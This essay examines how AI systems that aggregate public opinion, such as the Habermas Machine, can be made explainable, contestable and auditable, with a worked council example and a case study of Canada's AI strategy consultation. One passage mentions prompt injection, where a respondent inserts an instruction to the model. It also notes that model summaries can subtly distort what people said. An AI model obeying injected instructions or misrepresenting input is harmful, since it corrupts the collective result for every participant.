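# Contestability, transparency and appeal in AI systems that aggregate people's views

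## How AI systems turn many opinions into one result

An aggregator turns many people's opinions or preferences into one collective result, as an election does with ballots. AI aggregators do at least part of this with a large language model, the kind of text-generating system behind chatbots, so people can give their opinions in ordinary prose instead of ticking boxes on a form. The result may be a consensus statement, a short list of statements, a set of themes, a ranking or a set of rules for a chatbot.

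Polis, a related tool, is an online platform where people post short statements and vote on each other's. It has already contributed to national policymaking in Taiwan and Australia, and the United Nations has used a similar platform, Remesh, in peacebuilding (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation*, 2025).

People affected by such a result may want to know why the system produced it, challenge it, have an outsider check it, or change the procedure for next time. All of this depends on how the system turns opinions into a result, and when it uses language models, participants can't see much of that process. In the system that researchers have studied most closely, one model drafts the options, another predicts what each person would think of them, and a voting rule that few participants will have heard of picks the winner.

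### The Habermas Machine

That system is the Habermas Machine, which a team led from Google DeepMind built to help small groups find common ground on political questions. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. The name comes from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would reach agreement. Participants never talk to one another. Each deals privately with the machine, much as the two sides in a labour dispute may each deal privately with a mediator. One question takes about fifteen minutes:

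1. A group of about five people gets a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each person writes an opinion of 10 to 200 words.
2. A language model takes in all the opinions and writes sixteen candidate statements, which are drafts of a text that the whole group might endorse.
3. A second, smaller model predicts how each participant would rank the sixteen drafts, going by what that participant wrote.
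4. A voting rule, the Schulze method, combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner.
5. The system repeats steps 2 to 4 until it has several winners. Participants rank these themselves, and the Schulze method picks one statement from their real rankings.
6. Each participant writes a private critique of that statement. The models go through the same steps again with the critiques as extra input, and participants rank the revised statements.
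7. Participants choose between the first winning statement and the revised one, and mostly prefer the revised one.

This process contains one election inside another. The votes in step 4 are a model's guesses, while in step 5 people vote themselves. According to *habermas machine*, an explainer on the forum LessWrong, participants normally rank four statements at a time. If each of the four is the winner among sixteen drafts, the models have written 64 drafts and the group has seen four of them.

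The guesses come from a model that gives each pair of participant and statement a score, $r_i(s)$, for how much participant $i$ would agree with statement $s$. The team trained it on rankings from earlier participants, which they broke up into pairs. It learned scores that fit those pairs under the Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons:

$$P(i \text{ prefers } s \text{ to } t) = \frac{e^{r_i(s)}}{e^{r_i(s)} + e^{r_i(t)}}$$

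Sorting the drafts by score gives the predicted ranking but discards the size of the gaps between scores. One draft ranks above another whether the model gives it a 51% or a 99% chance of pleasing someone more.

There is a reason to discard the gaps. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that adding up strengths of preference assumes one person's strength means the same as another's, and that it rewards participants who exaggerate. They also mention methods that would carry the model's uncertainty through to the count. Someone has to choose a method, and that choice can change which statement wins.

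Tessler and colleagues ran ablation tests, removing components of the machine to see what each contributed. They report in the 2026 paper that the simulated election did the most to produce statements that groups strongly endorsed. They also doubt that any model will ever predict people's preferences perfectly, and they worry that errors may affect people who write in non-standard English or have trouble putting their views into words more than others. They suggest exploring the idea of showing people their predicted rankings so that they can correct them.

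The drafting step also contains hidden choices. Apart from preventing exact repeats, the team built in no mechanism to make the sixteen drafts cover the range of views in the group. A view that appears in none of the drafts cannot win, however accurate the predictions are. The drafting model can also add material. In a session on compulsory voting that *habermas machine* reproduces from the original paper's supplement, the winning statement included a proposal that the government invest in non-coercive ways of raising turnout, which none of the participants had brought up. They may well have liked the idea, but it can't be traced back to any participant's opinion.

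Participants in the experiments did know that an algorithm had written the statements.

### The Schulze method

Markus Schulze proposed the Schulze method in 1997. More than 200 organisations use it, including the software project Debian, according to *The Schulze Method of Voting* (Schulze 2018), a paper he still updates. The method first compares the options two at a time, counting how many voters rank each one above the other. If one option beats every other option head to head, it wins and the count ends.

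Sometimes no option does. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, give an example with 23 voters and three options, here relabelled X, Y and Z:

| Voters | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| 4 | X Y Z |
| 4 | X Z Y |
| 9 | Y Z X |
| 4 | Z X Y |
| 2 | Z Y X |

X beats Y by 12 to 11, Y beats Z by 13 to 10, and Z beats X by 15 to 8, so the majority preferences form a cycle.

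The Schulze method breaks the circle by counting indirect victories. A path from one option to another is a chain of head-to-head comparisons, and a path is as strong as its weakest link. Write $N[a,b]$ for the number of voters who prefer $a$ to $b$. When every voter ranks every option, the strength of the strongest path from $a$ to $b$ is

$$P[a,b] = \max_{\text{paths } a = c_1, \dots, c_m = b} \; \min_{j} \; N[c_j, c_{j+1}]$$

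and $a$ defeats $b$ if $P[a,b] > P[b,a]$. The winner is an option that nothing defeats. In the example, the strongest path from Y to X runs through Z, with links of 13 and 15, so its strength is 13. The strongest path from X back to Y is the direct one, with strength 12. Y therefore defeats X, even though one more voter prefers X to Y than the other way round. Y also defeats Z, by 13 to 12, and wins.

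Other rules elect different winners from the same ballots. The Borda count, which awards two points for a first place and one for a second, elects Z. Instant runoff, which drops the option with the fewest first places and passes those ballots to the voters' next choice, elects X. All of these rules are well established in the literature. The person who picks the rule may therefore decide the winner, and nothing in a simulated election prompts participants to notice.

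The Habermas Machine uses Schulze's method because the method is independent of clones, meaning that adding a copy that every voter ranks right next to the original neither helps nor hurts the original's side. This matters because sixteen drafts by one model will include some near-duplicates. Under a rule that counts only first places, two near-identical drafts split their supporters and may both lose to a draft that fewer people like.

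The rule does not always produce a single winner, and ties come up easily in a group as small as five. Suppose five people each rank three drafts and the majorities form a circle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Each ranking can agree with at most two of these three links, so the three majorities add up to at most ten votes, and at least two of them must be 3 to 2. Comparing the paths then always leaves two or three drafts undefeated, and the system needs a tie-break, perhaps a random one, to decide the result.

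### Five residents and a high street

A small example makes it easier to see where things can go wrong. A council asks five residents about closing the high street to cars. Its aggregator works like the simulated election in the Habermas Machine, but with three candidate statements. Statement A calls for permanent closure, B for a weekend trial, and C for wider pavements. From what the residents wrote, the model predicts these rankings:

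| Resident | Predicted ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| P1 | A B C |
| P2 | A B C |
| P3 | B C A |
| P4 | C B A |
| P5 | A C B |

P1, P2 and P5 prefer A to both B and C, while P3 and P4 prefer both B and C to A. A therefore beats each of the others by 3 to 2. This leaves no cycle for the Schulze method to resolve, so it selects A, and the council publishes A as the residents' collective statement.

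P5's true ranking is B A C, but the model put B last. With the true ranking, B beats A by 3 to 2 and C by 4 to 1, so the council would have published the weekend trial.

Nobody cheated, and the council applied its rule correctly, so a recount of the five predicted rankings will give A again. The error is in the ranking the model predicted for P5. Only P5 could recognise it, but P5 sees the published statement and has no way of knowing what ranking the model assigned.

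### Slates instead of a single statement

Even if the model had been right about P5, two of the five residents would have ranked the published statement last. A single statement can do little to represent their views. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) instead aims to produce a slate, a short list of statements that may contradict one another, each representing an equal share of the participants.

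Their method needs a language model for two jobs, which they call queries. A generative query takes a set of people and writes the statement that a given number of them would like best, judged by the least satisfied person in that number. A discriminative query predicts how much a given person would agree with a given statement. With $n$ participants and room for $k$ statements, the procedure is:

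1. Generate the statement that best suits some group of $n/k$ of the participants.
2. Add it to the slate, and match it to the $n/k$ participants who, by prediction, like it most.
3. Set those participants aside and repeat with the rest until the slate is full.

For a slate of two, the five residents are divided into a group of three and a group of two. A joins the slate first because P1, P2 and P5 are all predicted to rank it top. That leaves P3, who wants the weekend trial, and P4, who wants wider pavements. Unlike an ordinary election, the method can add a new option at this point. The model might write a statement that combines a weekend trial with wider pavements and suits both P3 and P4 better than a text that gives one of them a second choice.

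Fish and colleagues prove that the resulting slate satisfies a condition they call balanced justified representation. If at least $n/k$ people all value the same possible statement at a level $\theta$ or higher, then at least one of them must be matched to a statement on the slate that he or she values at $\theta$ or higher. This ensures some representation for any large enough group that shares a view, but it is a fairly weak guarantee for each individual, since one satisfied member is enough to meet it.

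The proof also assumes that the model answers both queries perfectly, which no model does. Boehmer and colleagues show that a weaker form of the guarantee holds even when the predictions are somewhat inaccurate and the generated statements fall somewhat short of the best possible. The guarantee weakens gradually as these errors grow, so knowing how strong it is in a given case requires measuring them.

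They also replace the fixed number of statements with a limit on total length. Suppose nine people hold an opinion and one person holds the opposite. A slate with one statement of equal length for each side would include everyone's opinion but badly mislead a reader about how many people hold each one. Their condition requires that the opinion held by nine people get nine tenths of the space.

In a trial on abortion policy with 100 US residents, 84 felt "excellently" or "exceptionally" represented by a slate of five statements, according to *Generative Social Choice*. A slate shows the disagreement, which is arguably more honest than a consensus text, but it leaves the decision to someone else. A council, for example, would still have to decide whether to close a street.

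### Simpler and less visible aggregators

Many aggregators produce a result without simulating an election. An operator can put every response into a single prompt and ask a language model for a summary or consensus statement. The model selects, weighs and drafts in one step, so there are no individual rankings to correct or count to redo. *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy* (Lazar and Manuali, 2024) observes that summarising, taken to its limit, is a decision procedure because it turns many different inputs into a single output.

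Theme classifiers sort responses under headings, and the operator reports the headings, often with the number of responses under each. Recursive Public, a project that Lazar and Manuali describe, gathered views on AI policy and used a language model to cluster similar arguments and topics. The choice of headings determines which differences between responses appear in the report. If "close the street for good" and "close it at weekends" are both placed under "supports pedestrianisation", the report omits the disagreement between P1 and P3.

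Some systems map opinion from votes instead of prose. *Computing Consensus* describes the process on Polis, where participants submit short statements on a topic the organisers have set, and the platform sends these to other participants to vote on. Software then groups people who voted alike and identifies statements on which the groups agree or disagree. This needs no language model, and the grouping does not use the reasons people give. Participants do not see how the software chose which statements to show them, or how finely it divided people into groups.

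A system can also apply a fairness rule while it writes the text. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) treats each token, the word or word fragment that a model adds at one step, as a small public decision in which the participants have a stake. There may then be no rejected drafts to compare with the final text, only a long series of these decisions.

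Aggregation is least visible when developers train a chatbot on people's preferences. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the developers train the chatbot to give answers that score well. Conitzer and colleagues point out that if the people disagree, fitting one reward model to all of their comparisons aggregates their preferences in a way that is opaque and possibly flawed. The developers may do this without choosing a voting rule or thinking of the process as a vote. They also don't publish a collective statement, so a person who thinks the result misrepresents them has only the chatbot's answers as evidence.

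## What explanation, challenge, audit and revision each require, and why

P5 could have corrected the model's mistake in a minute if the council had shown P5 the predicted ranking and been willing to change it. The council's system had no step for this. Four requirements cover what it lacked, and each comes with a test that a system can fail. The operator is whoever runs the aggregator, here the council.

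| Requirement | What it means | A system fails if |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Participants can find out how the system got from their input to this result | someone who reads the explanation still can't tell why another statement lost |
| Challenge | Participants can dispute the result and get a review | no reviewer has the power to change the result |
| Audit | Someone independent can check that the operator followed the announced procedure and that the result is faithful to what people said | the auditor has to take the operator's word for a step that affects the result |
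| Revision | The procedure itself can change when challenges or audits expose a fault | only the operator can propose a change, or nobody has to answer a proposal |

A true explanation can still fail to show a participant how the system used their view. The council could tell residents that a language model had considered all five opinions and that an established voting rule had picked the winner, but P5 would not learn how the model had counted their opinion. It would help P5 more to hear that permanent closure beat the weekend trial by 3 to 2, and that the model had counted P5 among the three.

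A complaints address alone does not pass the test for challenge. If none of the staff who answer it can withdraw or amend the statement, residents can only comment on it. Complaints often get no answer at all. *Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) cites a survey of 519 social media users, which found that some platforms had no review process and that many of the 230 users who appealed ran into difficulties, such as missing instructions or no response. Lyons and colleagues argue that contestability requires not only an explanation but also a way for people to lodge a challenge and a process for the organisation to review it.

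*Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (Hirsbrunner, Kleemann and Tahraoui, 2025) argues that the operator should bear the burden of proof. P5 would then only have to say "that is not my ranking", and the council would have to show that its model had P5's ranking right.

Recounting the predicted rankings would clear the council, so an audit also has to compare those rankings and the published text with what residents wrote.

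Replacing statement A with statement B would fix one consultation, but the model would keep misreading people who write like P5 until someone revised the procedure, for instance by having residents confirm their rankings before the count. How much say participants should have over such revisions is a question about levels of democratic control.

### Contesting the result, the reasoning or the whole model

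Two residents can object to the same statement and need different things from the council. *Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation* (Leofante, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between contesting a particular output, contesting the reasoning that led to it, and contesting the model as a whole. In the paper's example, a bank's model follows three rules: a person with a job and no career breaks counts as continuously employed, continuously employed people get loans, and nobody else does.

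Suppose a lender refuses a loan to an applicant who took parental leave. She can contest the output just by saying that she should have got the loan. If she knows that the model treated her leave as a break in employment, she can contest the reasoning. A regulator can contest the model without referring to any particular applicant, on the grounds that its definition of continuous employment doesn't allow for legitimate breaks.

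In the high street case, P3 can object, without knowing anything about the model, that permanent closure was P3's last choice. P5's complaint is about the reasoning, since it depends on where the model placed the weekend trial. A disability group might contest the whole system on the grounds that the model misreads people who write very little.

People can contest an output without an explanation, though having one makes for a better challenge. To contest the reasoning, they need a faithful account of the steps the model took in their case, meaning one that reflects what the model really did. To contest a whole model, they need an account of how it behaves across all inputs. Leofante and colleagues warn that one common kind of explanation, which picks out the words that most affected an output, does not show how the model got from those words to its answer. If the council told P5 that the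 word "shops" had mattered most, P5 still wouldn't know that the model had put the weekend trial last.

An operator who promises that people can "challenge the result" should therefore say whether they can also challenge the reasoning and the model. Leofante and colleagues also count redress as part of contestability. For the bank, they suggest adding exceptions for parental leave and training, which would help later applicants as well as the one who complained.

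### Where the requirements come from

In *What Should Be Done with Equity Theory?*, the social psychologist Leventhal (1980) set out six rules by which people judge whether a procedure for deciding who gets what is fair. Tyler, in *What is procedural justice* (1988), lists them as consistency, the suppression of bias, accuracy, correctability, representation and ethicality. Correctability means that someone can amend or reverse a bad decision. It is separate from accuracy because even a careful procedure produces mistakes.

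Tyler also describes Thibaut and Walker's earlier distinction between control over the evidence and control over the decision. Residents in a simulated election have some control over the evidence because they write the opinions, but a model and a voting rule determine the decision. A challenge route lets residents add evidence after seeing how the model represented the opinions they first wrote, and it can do this without giving them control over the decision.

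Leventhal's rules describe how people judge the fairness of procedures, but people can misjudge it. For example, a friendly interface might make an unfair procedure feel fair. Norman Daniels and James Sabin asked instead what entitles an institution to expect people to accept a decision that goes against them. Their answer, accountability for reasonableness, dates from a 1997 article on health insurers, according to *Accountability for Reasonableness as a Framework*.

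Rid, in *Justice and procedure*, adapts one of Daniels's examples. A health provider has to decide whether to pay for an expensive chemotherapy that gives about 60% of patients with no other options two more months of life. Some people would give these patients a last chance, and others would spend the money where it does more good. No agreed principle settles the matter, so Daniels and Sabin look for agreement on a process that meets four conditions:

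- **Publicity:** the provider makes its decisions and its reasons public.
- **Relevance:** fair-minded people can accept those reasons as relevant to meeting health needs with limited resources.
- **Revision and appeal:** people can challenge decisions, and there is a mechanism for resolving disputes.
- **Enforcement:** voluntary or public regulation makes sure that the other conditions hold.

Publicity calls for explanation, the appeals condition calls for challenge and revision, and enforcement seems to require some form of audit. None of the four requirements corresponds to relevance, which is difficult to satisfy when a language model is used. The council may be able to tell P5 that the weekend trial got the lowest score, but a score isn't a reason that P5 could weigh and reject.

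Institutions can also revise their decisions without letting anyone appeal. In *Accountability for reasonableness*, Daniels (2000) commented on a study of committees that decided on new technologies in cancer and heart care. The committees revised their decisions, which became more sensitive to differences between patients, but Daniels still wanted a way for the people affected to appeal. Similarly, an operator can quietly improve the prompts between consultations without giving the people affected a way to appeal.

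Rid doubts that meeting the four conditions is enough to make a decision fair. Any outcome at a roulette table is fair as long as nobody has tampered with the wheel. In a criminal trial, there is a correct answer about whether the accused did it, and the court sometimes gets it wrong. Rid thinks accountability for reasonableness differs from both because principles of justice rule out some decisions, such as those that discriminate by race, and people use a fair process to choose among the rest.

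A review can settle some questions about an aggregator by establishing facts, as a court does. For example, it can ask P5 whether they prefer the weekend trial to wider pavements. But the choice between the Schulze method and the Borda count has no factual answer, because the two can elect different winners from the same ballots and no auditor can say which winner is correct. The council can only choose its rule openly before the count, and let people argue for a different one next time.

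The philosopher Philip Pettit argues for allowing challenges even when people's views have been counted correctly, and *Contesting the public interest in AI governance* (Cohen and Suzor, 2024) applies his argument to AI companies. The majority may not recognise a threat to an interest everyone shares, such as freedom from harassment, if that threat falls mainly on a marginalised group. Better voting methods don't solve this, so people also need to be able to contest decisions through bodies such as courts and ombudsmen.

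Suppose P4 wants wider pavements because P4 uses a wheelchair. Even with everyone's true rankings, wider pavements lose to both other statements. P4 can't point to a mistake in the predictions or the count, but can say that the result neglects everyone's shared interest in being able to get down the street. If people can challenge a result only by reporting errors, P4 can't raise this objection.

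According to Cohen and Suzor, this kind of contestation requires that people can organise, that power is divided, and that the public has information from independent sources. Divided power matters for the challenge test because a reviewer who answers to the operator may have the authority to change a result but never use it. An audit supplies the independent information.

The most recent list comes from Beth Simone Noveck's *Democracy's Compression Problem* (Reboot Democracy, August 2026), which proposes a standard for governments that use AI to digest public comments. Its criteria are fidelity to what people said, preservation of disagreement, traceability back to the evidence, contestability by the people represented, and a clear connection to decisions that matter. An audit would check fidelity and traceability. The connection to decisions goes beyond explanation, challenge, audit and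 revision, and it matters because a council could satisfy all four and then ignore the resulting statement. Noveck's list does not mention revising the procedure.

### Why the losing side needs a process it can check

Lazar and Manuali judge uses of language models in democracy against six values, three of which bear directly on aggregators. Equality means everyone has the same standing in the decision. Authorisation means those who act on people's behalf get their power from those people and answer to them. Conciliation means people with opposed interests can live with the outcome.

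A misread opinion damages equality, because P5's view counted towards something P5 didn't believe. An invented detail damages authorisation, because the council may act in residents' names on a proposal none of them made. Conciliation, the value Lazar and Manuali stress most, depends most on whether people can check the process.

The argument starts from ordinary majority voting. Someone who loses a show of hands has a reason to accept the result, though not always a decisive one, because anyone can see how the votes produced it. *From General Principles to Procedural Values* makes the related point that people can accept a "not guilty" verdict as legitimate while believing it is wrong.

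Now suppose a language model produces the verdict. The losers can't inspect how the model reached it, and running the model again with a different random seed might give a different verdict. They also can't rule out that the model is biased, or that someone inserted an instruction to it in one of the responses (prompt injection). Lazar and Manuali add that any summary will help one side more than the other, so if its accuracy is open to doubt, the side it hurts has a reason to dismiss it.

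"Can LLMs Advance Democratic Values?" concludes that language models should stay out of formal democratic decisions. It argues that procedures for settling competing claims must be "fair, simple, secure, transparent and contestable", and that language models can't currently meet these criteria and perhaps never will.

This conclusion seems too sweeping for systems that keep the voting rule separate from the model. If the council publishes the five rankings, anyone can count them by hand, and each resident can confirm their own. The drafting of the statements stays opaque, but much of the decision is transparent. The argument applies fully to single-prompt summaries, which involve no count. It is harder to defend these systems as simple, because most people understand a show of hands but few could explain how the Schulze method uses strongest paths to resolve a cycle.

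### If participants endorse the statement

One reply is that none of this matters if people read the final statement and agree with it. They are the best judges of their own views, and a vote on a finished text is quick and easy to check. In the Habermas Machine experiments, participants ranked the leading statements themselves, and most people in the *Generative Social Choice* trial felt well represented by the slate. Similarly, when both sides sign a mediator's text, few people ask how the mediator came up with it.

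People can endorse only the statements they are shown. Suppose the council asks residents whether they accept permanent closure, and each says yes unless closure is their last choice. P1, P2 and P5 say yes, so the statement passes by 3 to 2. If the council had asked about the weekend trial, all five would have said yes. The vote on closure is genuine, but no one can tell from it that a more popular statement lost because of a prediction error.

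Lazar and Manuali raise the same possibility, that participants might have endorsed another slate more. They also suspect that some generated statements win approval because they are vague enough to hide disagreement. For example, all five residents would probably agree that the high street should be pleasant to walk along, but the council would still not know what to do about the cars.

Other parts of their reply are weaker. They assume that the 16% of people who gave lower ratings in the *Generative Social Choice* trial saw a significant divergence between the statements and the input, but a lower rating doesn't necessarily mean that. They also expect people to be more discriminating when more is at stake. That is plausible, but it also supports the opposing argument, since approval from a demanding group is better evidence than approval from an easy-going one.

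A final vote with serious alternatives on the ballot would therefore remove much of the need for a separate challenge route. If residents could choose between closure and the weekend trial, P5's real vote would override the model's prediction. The vote would help P4 less, because P4 would lose, and it would not help people who live or work on the street but took no part in the consultation.

### Human summarisers are opaque too

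Lazar and Manuali want to hold models that summarise consultation responses to a higher standard than the officials governments have long relied on to read and summarise them. They accept that nobody can replay an official's reasoning, that officials get tired, have political views and skim, and that a model needn't be perfect to be an improvement. But they argue that people can hold a human summariser accountable, and that the biases of many different humans tend to cancel out, whereas one model can repeat the same bias in a huge number of consultations. Developers can also work directly on how a model summarises, so it is reasonable to expect more of it.

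When researchers used language models to summarise public comments on AI policy for a US government agency, the models often changed the meaning in subtle but significant ways. Other work suggests that models reproduce common points well but miss rare ones, which might include a warning from the few people a policy would badly hurt. These studies date from 2023 and 2024, so they are a poor guide to how often current models make such mistakes. The worry that one bias could spread everywhere depends less on the exact error rate.

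Human biases cancel out only if people err independently, and a team of officials who work for the same minister and follow the same instructions may all lean the same way. Accountability isn't clearly a reason to prefer humans either, since the official who publishes a model's summary can answer for it just as a manager answers for a junior's. Software even has an advantage here, because an auditor can change one sentence in a response and run the model again to see whether the summary changes. That test doesn't work on a person who has already read the original.

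The comparison mostly supports applying the same four tests to consultations that people summarise by hand. It does little to excuse an aggregator that fails them, particularly when its operator could have kept records that a human reader can't keep.

### Speed and finality

Councils have to make decisions, and nobody can act on statements that stay open to challenge for ever. Appeals also take time, cost money and may mainly serve residents who have time to write complaints.

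Research on courts suggests that people will accept some delay. MacCoun (2005) reports that the number of suits resolved through hearings in New Jersey rose significantly, although officials had assumed that litigants cared mainly about the money at stake and the cost of getting it. MacCoun draws on three decades of research showing that people care deeply about how an institution reaches a decision, even when the process they want is slow or expensive. In *Procedural Justice* (2004), Solum makes the philosophical case that fair procedure involves more than weighing accuracy against cost, and that people who stand to lose life, liberty or property are owed a meaningful chance to take part.

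A consultation about a high street is very different from a lawsuit, so this evidence only partly applies. Lazar and Manuali say that equality and authorisation matter far more when the state uses its coercive power than when people choose conversational norms for a chatbot. Cohen and Suzor likewise expect the right amount of contestability to vary with the system and its use. Letting people correct their rankings before the count may be enough for a workshop exercise, but residents should get a proper appeal if the council is going to close a road based on the result.

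A decision can become final only if challenges have a deadline, and a deadline is compatible with a right to challenge. Hirsbrunner and colleagues describe Kaminski and Urban's distinction between a contestation standard, which says only that people may contest a decision, and a contestation rule, which sets details such as notice and the time limits for complaints and replies. A council that adopts such a rule can say in advance when its statement will become final.

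Even then, a collective statement is harder to correct than a refused loan. The bank can reverse its decision on one applicant without changing anyone else's. When the council corrects P5's ranking, the weekend trial replaces permanent closure, and P1 and P2 lose their first choice. They have as good a claim as P5 to hear why, and to object if they think the correction is wrong. Each successful challenge can give someone else grounds for another, so the council will eventually have to stop hearing them, possibly with an error still in the result.

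## What to record and publish about the procedure

P5 can dispute the ranking the model predicted only if the council still has it. If the council's software counts the five rankings and saves only the winning statement, the council can't check P5's suspicion that the prediction was wrong. Running the model again may not produce the same ranking, so the council has to decide what to save before the first opinion comes in.

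### The records

A system with a simulated election should keep these records:

| Record | What someone can find out from it |
|---|---|
| Question wording and background material | whether the question steered people towards an answer |
| Recruitment: whom the operator invited and who replied | whose views are missing |
| Raw responses, exactly as people sent them | whether the result is faithful to them |
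| Responses removed or altered before the analysis, with reasons | whether the operator threw out genuine opinions as spam or duplicates |
| Full text of every prompt | whether the instructions favoured an outcome, or asked only for points of agreement |
| Exact model version, settings and random seed | whether a second run should give the same result |
| All candidate statements | whether a view never made it into any draft |
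| Predicted rankings | whether the model misread someone |
| Aggregation rule and tie-break | whether the right statement won |
| Human edits, with the text before and after | whether a phrase came from the model or from an official |
| Stopping rule: how many drafts, rounds and runs | whether the operator kept going until it liked the answer |

The stopping rule, which sets how many times the system is run, is easy to overlook. Suppose that, because drafting is partly random, the council's system picks permanent closure in 30% of runs. An official who wants closure and allows five runs has a $1 - 0.7^5$, or about 83%, chance of getting it at least once. The official can then publish only that run, and its records will look in order. To prevent this, the council has to announce the number of runs beforehand and log every run.

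The tie-break rule also has to be set before anyone sees the results, because if the Schulze method leaves three drafts undefeated, whoever chooses the rule at that point is choosing the winner.

Other aggregators leave different records. An outsider checking a single-prompt summary can examine only the prompt, the responses and any edits. A theme classifier should keep its list of themes and the themes it assigned to each response. It may also contain an unrecognised voting rule. The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) describes a tool that has several language models read each response and assigns a theme only if a majority of them agree. Requiring all of them to agree would lower the counts for many themes.

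### Who sees which records

The council can publish most of these records because they contain nothing about any individual: the question, the prompts, the model version, the rule, the tie-break and the stopping rule. It can usually publish the candidate statements too, once someone has checked that none of them repeats a detail that would identify a resident.

Each participant should get their response as the model received it, the ranking the model predicted for them, and a notice if the operator excluded their response. An auditor needs the complete records for all participants, including the links between each response, its ranking and the final count, and must keep them confidential.

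Deciding whether to publish the predicted rankings is harder. Publishing all five without names would let anyone redo the count, but neighbours could identify P4, who uses a wheelchair and is the only resident to put wider pavements first. A larger group doesn't always prevent this. Sixteen drafts can be ordered in about 21 trillion ways, so almost every ranking is unique, and someone who knows a neighbour's first few choices could look up the rest.

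The Schulze method needs only the head-to-head totals, so if the council publishes them for the three pairs of statements, anyone can confirm that A wins. Each resident checks their own ranking in private, and the auditor checks that the five rankings add up to the published totals.

Written opinions reveal more about respondents than rankings do. Transport for London tells respondents in its *AI Public Disclosure Statement* that it removes names, contact details and other identifying information before any AI tool processes their answers. It is sensible to remove this information and to tell people so before they write. But cleaning can also remove the substance of a response. If the software deletes a respondent's mention of using a wheelchair, the model doesn't receive their reason for wanting wider pavements. The auditor therefore needs the original text as well as the cleaned version.

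### Fixing the prompt and the rule in advance

If the council publishes its prompt only after the count, P3 may suspect that officials rewrote it once they had read the responses. A cryptographic hash can settle this. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string that acts as its fingerprint. The widely used function SHA-256 turns the word "hello" into 64 characters beginning 2cf24dba, while "Hello" gives a string beginning 185f8db3. The council would use it like this:

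1. Before the consultation opens, the council writes the prompts, model version, settings, seed, aggregation rule, tie-break and stopping rule into one file, $m$.
2. It adds a long random number, $r$, and computes the hash $c = H(r \,\|\, m)$, where the bars mean that one follows the other.
3. It prints $c$ in the consultation notice.
4. After the count, it publishes $r$ and $m$. Anyone can compute the hash again and compare it with the notice.

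If officials had changed a single comma, the hashes would differ. To cheat, the council would need to prepare two different files with the same hash, which would take about $2^{128}$ attempts by brute force. Without the random number, someone who knew that the file was one of two standard templates could hash both and see which one matched. If the council fears that some people would exploit its prompt, it can keep the prompt secret while people are still writing and prove later what it was.

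After the consultation closes and before the model runs, the council can also hash each opinion together with a separate random number, publish the hashes and send each resident the number used for theirs. P5 can then confirm that the published hashes include one for their exact opinion, without being able to read anyone else's.

A matching hash proves that the file is the one the council had at the start. Proving that the council ran that file takes a replay or some other audit. The council could also post several hashes in obscure places and later point to whichever suited it, so only the hash in the notice should count. A file that names a commercial model can stay the same while the company changes the model behind the name. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?*, reports that the AI ethicist Joanna Bryson worries about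 such sudden changes. An operator that runs a downloaded model can avoid this problem by hashing the model file itself.

### Canada's AI strategy consultation

In October 2025 the Canadian government asked the public 26 questions about a new national AI strategy. More than 11,300 respondents sent about 64,600 answers, and a task force of 28 experts wrote 32 reports. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), the department in charge, released the results in February 2026. According to its report, *Engagements on Canada's Next AI Strategy* (2026), the department used survey software and four language models (Cohere Command A, OpenAI GPT-5 nano, Anthropic Claude Haiku and Google Gemini Flash) to clean the answers and sort them into themes. Staff reviewed the output at several stages. The report includes some of the models' text, either paraphrased or word for word.

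ISED disclosed its inputs well, publishing the questions, the public's answers and the experts' reports. But its account of the processing was poor, because it did not publish the prompts or explain what the cleaning changed. It also named Claude Haiku and Gemini Flash without version numbers, though each name covers several models.

ISED also states that the system had "at least a 90% success rate" in categorising responses. BetaKit, in *Ottawa releases findings from AI task force and public consultation*, pointed out that the department never explained how it determined success. The figure might mean that reviewers agreed with nine in ten of the labels, or only that the models found a usable label for nine in ten answers. If it means the first, and each answer had one label, up to 6,460 answers could be under the wrong heading. Those answers might be scattered at random, or they might include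 nearly all the ones that raised a particular unusual objection. If 1% of all answers raised that objection and the models mislabelled every one, the success rate could still be 99%.

The report also gives almost no counts of opinions. Respondents "strongly emphasized" the need for AI talent, but a reader can't tell whether that means 6,000 people or 600. Because the answers were public, journalists at BetaKit, a Canadian technology news site, could search them for lists of keywords. *We ran the numbers on Canada's AI consultation* found language about economic benefits in 35.6% of entries and about harms in 34.6%. Productivity came up in 21% of entries and environmental harm in 27%.

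These figures are rough, because an answer that dismisses worries about privacy still contains the word, and people tend to repeat words from the government's own questions, such as "risks", "investment" and "ethically". The report follows the order of eight topics that ISED had set before the consultation, although BetaKit suggests that it overstated interest in productivity by listing AI adoption second. When BetaKit asked the minister's office how the government had weighted the responses, the office did not say.

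In *An Illusion of Consensus*, the law professor Michael Geist (2026) gave all 32 expert reports to ChatGPT and Perplexity, asked for the main themes and disagreements, and compared the results with the official summary. He concluded that the government had softened the experts' advice until real disputes disappeared. For example, the experts agreed that trust matters, but some wanted regulation quickly while others feared that broad rules would slow deployment and hurt Canadian firms. The official summary describes "widespread support" for safeguards and streamlined regulation. Geist also found that the experts blamed Canada's trouble partly on slow government decisions, and that some thought grants were shielding companies from the market.

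Geist is right that the official summary omits the argument against grants, but he goes too far in saying that it doesn't engage with procurement. The summary calls for the government to act as an early customer and reform how it buys. The ChatGPT summary he posted, *Synthesis of Common Themes Across 32 AI Task Force Submissions* (2026), itself found "a striking level of consensus on diagnosis", with narrower disagreements about policy. Jaxson Khan, a former ISED adviser who read some of the reports, came to much the same view, according to BetaKit.

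Geist also asked his models for disagreements, whereas ISED says it used its models to "identify common themes". This difference in instructions could explain much of the difference in tone. ISED also looked for minority opinions, on the advice of outside researchers, but without its prompts readers can't tell how thoroughly the models searched for them or whether officials softened the text afterwards.

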